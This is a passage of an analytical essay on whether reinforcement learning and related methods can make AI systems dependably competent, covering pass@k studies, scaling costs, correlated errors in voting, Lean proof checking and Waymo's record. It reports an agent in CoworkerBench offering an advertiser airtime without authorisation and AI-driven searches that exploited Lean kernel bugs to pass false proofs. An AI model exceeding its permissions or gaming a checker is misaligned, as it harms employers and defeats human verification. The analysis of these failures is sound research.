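The world also changes after training ends. A model with a search tool can look up a new tax rate or the manual for a new program. It is harder to look up a rule that nobody has written down, such as which colleague expects to approve a decision. Even if such cases are rare, they can cause trouble in a large volume of work.

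But a model can succeed on new cases. GPT-6 Astra won almost all of the private ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it had to discover. The third premise supports the conclusion only if new cases also produce more failures than are acceptable for a job, and evaluators have to measure that for each job.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens them

The claim about reinforcement learning is the most disputed of the four. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. They gave each model many attempts at every problem, up to 1,024 in some tests. If training had added new abilities, the trained model should have solved more problems than the untrained one at any equal number of attempts.

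The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt (pass@1), but the original models overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model also loses some of those solutions during training. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions, did expand the set of problems the model could solve.

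The original models may have been guessing, since wrong reasoning can lead to the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest school problems that the models could solve. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Wen and colleagues checked for guessing on a larger scale, counting an attempt as correct only if a judging model also rated the reasoning as valid. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

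*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the falling pass@k to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few solutions, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

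When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the original model's. The model would have learned nothing from those problems under GRPO, but Chen and colleagues scored each failure as −1, which presumably let the failures change the weights. Even in ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

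The dispute continued through 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that training can make a model lose rare correct solutions it had before. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. A February survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a rough consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

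The distinction between sharpening existing skills and adding new ones is unclear in any case. As with long tasks, better accuracy on each step makes a long chain of reasoning much more likely to succeed, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this to explain how new abilities appear. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes a 20-step chain about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95 per cent, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training has only sharpened the steps, but a user who tries the problem once would reasonably say that the model had gained an ability.

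Sharpening improves reliability. A model that used to solve a problem one time in ten and now solves it nine times in ten is far more useful to someone who can't check the answer. Yue and colleagues' results count against the view that reinforcement learning finds new methods, but support the view that it makes models more dependable on the kinds of problem in training. Yue and colleagues used models that were small by today's standards, and suggested that more training or more interaction with an environment might change the result.

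### Whether the gains reach work without automatic checks

For open-ended work, it matters more whether practice on mathematics and code also improves performance elsewhere. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open models and found that, for most of those that had become good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, whereas the copy trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Gains can therefore transfer, depending on the training method as well as the subject.

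Developers can also train on more subjects. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a small model at length on five kinds of task. The model's results improved by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 54.8 in logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in following instructions. These gains show that one model can improve at several kinds of task at once, but because it had practised all five, they can't show whether it would also improve at a kind it hadn't practised.

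For work without a right answer, developers can use rubric-based rewards. People or a model write a list of criteria for each task, such as "warns that the two drugs interact", and a judging model decides which of them an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, with better results than rewards based on a judge's single overall rating. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes training models to reason from experts' demonstrations, without a checker.

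Rubrics weaken the claim that reinforcement learning is limited to mathematics and code, but a rubric is still a list of checks. A model trained on one improves at what the list contains, as the judge interprets it. Without such a list, CoworkerBench's judges approved most failed workdays. A rubric can penalise an agent for offering an advertiser a slot without permission only if someone anticipated that the agent might do so.

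Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in mathematics and programming, which seems to support the fourth premise. But WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, also consists of code that software grades automatically. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions. If so, the results fit the claim that models improve fastest at what developers train them for, and that automatic checks matter because they make that training easier. Models have also improved at some judgement tasks, such as rating philosophical arguments, but not at choosing between research proposals.

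### Sutskever, Kruer and Patel

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, described a coding assistant that adds a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

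Sutskever had two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or developers might choose training tasks that resemble the public tests on which they want to do well. He illustrated the second explanation with two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does nearly as well after 100. Most people would expect the student who practised less to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the other one. This is only an analogy, and the models it described are now a year old, but the uneven results of later models fit it fairly well.

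Jay Kruer argued in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (September 2026) that an OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was little evidence of how well models would do most jobs. A theorem is the best possible case, because its statement is an exact specification that mathematicians have already examined for decades, and a program can check the proof. For other work, someone has to write the specification or review the output. In Kruer's view, models do well only "within a small neighborhood of the specific tasks they've been trained on", and companies can leave them unsupervised only where failure does little harm, the task is narrow, or rigorous specification is already part of the job.

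Kruer does not measure that neighbourhood, and the results on unfamiliar games and longer chains of skills suggest it is wider than "small" implies. The point about specification is stronger, because most of the failures in CoworkerBench's days involved things an employer would expect but might never write down.

Patel moved in the opposite direction. Until autumn 2026, Patel had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. That November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was models' progress in mathematics, from struggling with four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that models are good at, because researchers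 can check whether a new training method lowers the error on a held-out text.

This prediction departs from the critics' view less than it seems to. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, still described AI as worse than people at almost everything, and GPT-6 as a narrow system that could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't edit Patel's videos. Patel's prediction requires models that are strong only in checkable fields to discover better ways of training, but it doesn't require today's training to produce general competence. Its weak point is the step from better scores on checkable measures to better judgement everywhere. In support of that step, Patel cites reasoning models, which developers first built for mathematics and simple coding and which proved useful much more widely.

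Others who follow the same evidence expect slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion later that month in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### Three conclusions of different strength

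To "secure" reliability could mean ruling out every failure, or making failures rare enough for the work in question. The conclusion follows easily under the first meaning, but no person or teaching method meets that standard either. The second meaning is the useful one, and under it the critics could be defending any of three claims.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Current methods have not secured dependable general competence yet | Models with good scores still differ from what users need, and ordinary work exposes this too often |
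| Current methods can never secure it | No feasible amount of extra data, practice and checking would make such failures rare enough |
| No training can secure it | Every possible way of learning has the same limit |

The weakest claim requires just the first three premises, and only as descriptions of the present. The premise about reinforcement learning isn't required, though it helps to explain where failures occur. Tests using easy questions and simulated workdays support the claim directly, so it depends little on the argument.

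Critics can establish the middle claim only if all four premises hold permanently. Reinforcement learning would have to improve only what software can check, but the evidence shows at most that it mainly improves those things. Rubrics and transfer would have to stay too weak to compensate. New kinds of cases would have to keep arriving faster than developers can cover them, or than models can learn to handle them without specific practice. The experiments on combining skills don't support such strong conclusions.

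Earlier attempts to infer a lasting limit from current failures have also held up poorly. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reported that results on multistep logic puzzles suggested "a hard limit" to language models' abilities. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025, granted that training could fix each of the simple failures it described, but doubted that models that needed this help could handle any kind of novel reasoning. Models have since learned unfamiliar games on the spot and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These successes don't refute the middle claim, since a model can do something difficult once and still be unreliable, but they are a reason to want more evidence than a list of current failures.

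The middle claim may also matter less than it seems. If Patel is right that models will soon help to invent better methods, the claim could be true of today's methods and still be weak evidence about the systems of 2030.

People sometimes defend the strongest claim with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s. In the simplest form of the theorems, all learning methods have the same average error on unseen cases if one gives equal weight to every way the world could be. Suppose three unseen cases each have the answer yes or no. There are eight possible sets of answers, and any three guesses will include 1.5 correct ones on average across the eight, whatever the learner saw before.

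The theorems depend on that equal weighting. It describes a world where past cases give no information about future ones, so a tile could slide one way in a million puzzles and another way in the next. Language, software and office work have regularities that a learner can use. The theorems also apply to every learner, so if they ruled out dependable competence in a structured world, they would rule it out for people too.

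A defender of the strongest claim could answer that people start with useful assumptions from evolution, which no training method supplies. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but thinks it unlikely for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. Since people still learn both robustly, he takes this as proof that better generalisation "can be done", though perhaps by a method that nobody has published. The no-free-lunch theorems are compatible with this, because they show that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world but don't limit how well a training method could provide them.

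## Ways of raising reliability and what they cost

When a trained system isn't reliable enough for a job, developers can make the model larger, let it reason for longer, compare several of its answers, or check them with another program. Organizations that use the system can also narrow the job and review the results. Each method reduces some kinds of failure but does little about others, and what it takes to remove the last few errors varies enormously.

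### The cost of each further cut in errors

In many machine-learning systems, error falls as a power of the resources spent:

error ∝ C^(−a)

Here C may be computation, data or model size, and a is an exponent that researchers estimate from experiments. Cutting error tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much C.

| Exponent a | Cost of halving the error | Cost of a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times |
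| 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/10 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) puts the exponents for language models at 0.05 to 0.10 and calls this unsustainable. These figures describe the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, not how often it fails a task. Some of that loss can never be removed, because several words could sensibly come next. Critics argue that the exponent is nearer one third once this part is subtracted. Succi and colleagues reply that this part makes up so much of the loss in large models that the total still falls slowly.

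They are right about the total, but a model doesn't fail a job because it can't guess which of two synonyms a writer chose. The critics' exponent is therefore probably the better guide to mistakes. Under that exponent, a tenfold cut in mistakes would still take 1,000 times as much data and a model 1,000 times as large. Computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it would grow about a millionfold.

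Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving software at Tesla for five years, gave a more hopeful account in a 2025 interview with Patel, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. He described a "march of nines", in which raising reliability from 90 to 99 per cent takes as much work as raising it from 99 to 99.9. Tesla completed two or three of these steps in those five years, and at that pace two more would take three to five years.

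If each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says, going from 90 to 99.9 per cent takes two more units of work. If the failure rate falls as a power of computation with an exponent of one half, the same improvement takes 10,000 times the computation. Both accounts can be true, because besides adding computation, engineers find out which situations cause failures, collect data on them and change the method.

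The longest time horizon rose from 110 minutes to 27 hours in about a year and a half. If the risk of failure is roughly constant during a task, failures per hour of work fell almost fifteenfold. At an exponent of 0.1, computation would have had to grow nearly 500 billion times to produce that drop alone, which is impossible. Better methods and data must explain much of the gain, even allowing for the differences between METR's older and newer tasks.

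Some errors remain no matter how much a developer spends. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues mathematically that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much information the available context contains about the right output. More context removes part of the shortfall, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself. For example, an agent can learn that a particular client hates phone calls from a line in its notes, but not from more training.

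### Longer reasoning and self-checking

A model that reasons for longer can try an approach, notice a contradiction and start again. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they had increased the thinking time of the model they entered in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from minutes to hours, with "surprising gains". Mathematics suits this method because a problem contains everything needed to solve it, and a mistake often leads to a visible contradiction.

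Extra reasoning helps less with mistakes that come from misreading a picture or misjudging a role. On Humanity's First Exam, it helped less with images than with text, and on CoworkerBench it did more to get work finished than to prevent forbidden actions.

Self-checking can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and corrects half of its errors on review reaches 95 per cent accuracy. But if it also changes 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones, it reaches only 90.5 per cent, at perhaps twice the cost. Self-checking is worthwhile only when a model is much better at recognising errors than at avoiding them.

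### Voting and shared errors

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its runs fail independently, at least two of three runs will be right 97.2 per cent of the time. Five runs raise this to 99.1 per cent, so fivefold computation buys a tenfold cut in errors. No realistic scaling exponent offers anything close to that. The bargain depends entirely on independence:

| How the runs fail | One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
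|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Half of the failures are on questions the model always gets wrong | 90% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Always on the same questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, even a million runs couldn't get past 95 per cent. The best models' failures on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few families, so voting would probably help these models less than the top row suggests.

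Different models also share many errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that pairs of models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, especially when the models were more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably accounts for some of that loss.

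*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an upper limit on the accuracy of combined models. If β is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, then no vote among them, and no program that picks which model to ask, can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. Across 67 models, β was 5.2 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 12.7 per cent on graduate science questions with free-form answers. The mathematics figure rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may have wrong answer keys, since a wrong key is one possible reason that every model was marked wrong.

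The limit, which is the score from choosing the best model for each question, is also hard to reach. On one mixture of tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 per cent, and perfect choices would have raised that to 96.7. The best program that Chen trained to choose between the models gained about a tenth of that difference, a result indistinguishable from zero. When GPT-5-mini made the choices instead, it sent every question to the model that was best overall.

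Buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope. For two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors,

chance that both accept the same false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[ p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ]

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5 per cent if their errors are independent and can be as high as 5 per cent if they aren't. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured shared errors among 15 open models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both got wrong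 fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

The formula shows why the effect is small. If both models wrongly accept 20 per cent of false claims, the same drop in correlation lowers their shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving both error rates at the original correlation would lower them to 4.2 per cent. A more accurate second model usually helps more than one that is more different from the first. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models, acting as judges, provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

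Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right. In the small sample of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all missed the same six of 46 science questions, and they tended to give their shared wrong answers consistently.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare and discard. A program can count votes for numerical answers, but comparing business plans requires a judge. An agent can't discard an email it has already sent to a client, so it has to vote on the draft first. This helps if some of the runs recognise the problem. In CoworkerBench, all five judges approved the unauthorised offer of airtime every time they read it, so a vote among them would not have stopped it.

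### External checkers and the mathematics release

A dependable checker raises reliability more than a vote does, because it needs only one right answer among many wrong ones. OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 is an example. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

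The model therefore produced nothing publishable on nine out of ten problems. It would be far too unreliable for a job that required solving every assigned problem, but it is very valuable as a source of theorems because mathematicians see only the successes.

Selection of this kind puts heavy demands on the checker. Let s be the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes. If it passes every right attempt,

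share of accepted results that are right = s / [ s + (1 − s) · f ]

The less often a model succeeds, the more the reliability of the accepted results depends on the checker. With a success rate s of 9.3 per cent, the share of problems on which OpenAI published results, a checker that passes one wrong attempt in 20 would leave a third of the accepted results wrong. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, the checker could pass only about one wrong attempt in 1,000. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the first checker would already meet that target.

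Mathematics has a good enough checker. In a formal proof, software checks every step down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Lean is the proof-checking language most popular with mathematicians. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean helps, because a single error placed at random would have had a 55 per cent chance of being in a paper without Lean code. The better reason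 to trust the checked proofs is that Lean rejects steps that don't follow, and a wrong sign usually produces such a step.

Formal proofs now take much less time to produce. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long, and the mathematician Anthropic asked to examine it needed a machine with 96 processor cores to check it.

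Finding the proofs was also fairly cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost including failures was nearly eleven times that for each problem with a result.

#### A trustworthy checker

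A program that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a fault in the checker. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks each step. The bug allowed a proof of any statement (Lean release notes, 2026). The developers fixed it within an hour of the report, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, the developers fixed three more bugs of this type, which they had found by using AI to attack the kernel.

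A second, separately written checker gives less protection than it seems to. The one that Lean's developers mention didn't share the July bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Two checkers with independent faults protect well against accidental errors, but much less well against a search for proofs that fool both. Repeated attempts can also get a wrong answer through without a deliberate exploit. If a checker passes one wrong attempt in 1,000 at random, a model that makes 1,000 attempts at an impossible problem has a 63 per cent chance of getting one through.

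#### A correct specification

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally excludes every interesting case, Lean will accept a short proof that covers only trivial ones.

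Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered more, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. Just stating the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. But checking those lines is far less work than reading the proof, and people need to check each definition only once.

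Checkers are weaker outside formal mathematics. Maintainers would have refused to merge many code changes that passed unit tests. Even in mathematics, a specialist must spend time checking a proof that has no Lean code. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) makes this point about ten research problems that the company's model attempted in February. Writing a complete specification for a client email or a research plan could take longer than writing the email or plan itself.

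### Training for consistency and abstention

Developers can also reward consistency. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each successful run, so the expected reward on a task is p, the model's chance of success. A developer could instead reward a group of k runs only if all of them succeed, which makes the expected reward p^k. The expected reward then rises with p at a rate of k · p^(k−1). With k at 4, that rate is 2.9 when the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time and 0.004 when it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1 for ordinary training in both cases. This training would therefore focus almost entirely on tasks the model has nearly mastered and teach it very little about tasks it usually fails.

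Another approach rewards a model for giving the same answer to several wordings of a question. The method needs no answer key, so a developer can use it on almost any material. But a model can also earn the reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, which anyone can see without knowing the answer. A model that accepts only the second is wrong but consistent, so no contradiction check can detect the error. Probes trained on both halves of each pair often failed in this second way. Rewarding consistency alone could therefore remove the contradictions and leave the other errors, so it needs to be combined with a reward for correct answers.

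Training a model to abstain changes which tasks it attempts. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* recounts that OpenAI's model gave no answer, rather than a plausible wrong one, to the hardest problem of the 2025 olympiad. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half of SimpleQA's questions.

How much it helps for an agent to hand tasks back depends on discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates the tasks it would fail from those it would complete. Suppose an agent would fail 10 of 100 tasks and hands 20 back to its manager. If those 20 include eight of the failures, the agent gets 97.5 per cent of the remaining tasks right, and the manager has to do 12 tasks that the agent could have handled. If the agent picks the 20 at random, it still gets only 90 per cent right, so handing them back hasn't made it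 more reliable. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was close to random at identifying the tasks they would fail.

### Narrowing the job and reviewing the work

An employer can get some of the same benefit by limiting the system to tasks chosen in advance. A narrow job has a stable mix of cases, so testers can draw a representative sample and put a meaningful bound on the failure rate. The employer gives up the breadth that made a general-purpose system attractive.

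Another option is to put fixed controls on the agent's actions. The station in CoworkerBench could have set its email system to hold any offer of airtime until the sales manager approved it. That would have worked however the agent reasoned, but someone would have had to foresee the problem, and the manager would have had to review every offer.

Human review is more flexible. A reviewer who catches and fixes 80 per cent of failures raises a 90 per cent success rate to 98 per cent. Review saves money only if checking is much quicker than doing the work, as it is for a formatted table but often not for a legal argument. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of failures as the system improves, because someone who has approved 500 good drafts in a row is unlikely to read the next one as carefully.

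Staged deployment limits the damage while evidence accumulates. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three implies that an employer should expect no more than about three failures in the next 3,000 similar cases. Each stage without failures justifies a larger one. The method is slow, and the employer has to start again for new kinds of cases or a new model.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best example of a machine-learning system that has become highly reliable at a job where failures can kill people. By the end of June 2026, they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human benchmarks for the same cities, they were in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury, regardless of who was at fault.

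The second figure amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes with injuries, or roughly one every 1.5 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo produces these figures itself, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to federal authorities.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo has only now driven about 275 million miles, which is Kalra and Paddock's minimum if there are no deaths.

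Waymo's cars reached this standard within strict limits. According to Quartz, they drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not motorways. Driving also suits a highly reliable system, because every trip has the same goal, a crash is easy to recognise, and a car can usually slow down or stop when its software cannot interpret a situation. The company added cities gradually, and its June analysis was the first to include Atlanta (Waymo, 2026).

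Waymo's record shows that learned systems can be dependable. It is much weaker evidence about general competence, because Waymo first limited the conditions its cars would drive in and then spent years working on the failures within them. An office assistant's work has no comparable limits. A company could set some, for example by letting the assistant handle only refunds under $50, but the assistant would then have a narrow job.

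### Whether institutions can do the rest

Hospitals and courts get fairly dependable results from unreliable people by using second opinions, appeals and a division of duties. Some argue that AI systems don't need to be individually dependable either, as long as organisations arrange them in the same way.

Several people contributed to the repair of Lean. One published the false proof, a second reduced it to a short test case and reported it, the developers wrote a fix, and another colleague reviewed it. OpenAI's theorems are going through a slower version of the same process. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advised the company called the release "The beginning, not the completion". theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quotes a forecast in which nearly every item ends with "This will take time." According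 to the forecast, people will eventually read, understand and where necessary repair the proofs, and will also find and fix more bugs in Lean.

One weakness of the comparison is that institutions rely on their members making different mistakes. A second doctor is useful because they trained differently and have made different errors in the past. If nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes, a company that staffs every department with copies of the same model has far fewer independent checks than its organisation chart shows. People can also lose their money, reputation or freedom when they approve something they shouldn't have, and there is no obvious way to give a model the same reason to be careful.

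The volume of output is also a problem. Mathematicians could absorb 722 papers in one day partly because so many came with proofs that a computer could check. Strategy papers can't be checked that way, so an organisation that received as many overnight would have to hire many readers, trust the machines that wrote them, or leave most unread.
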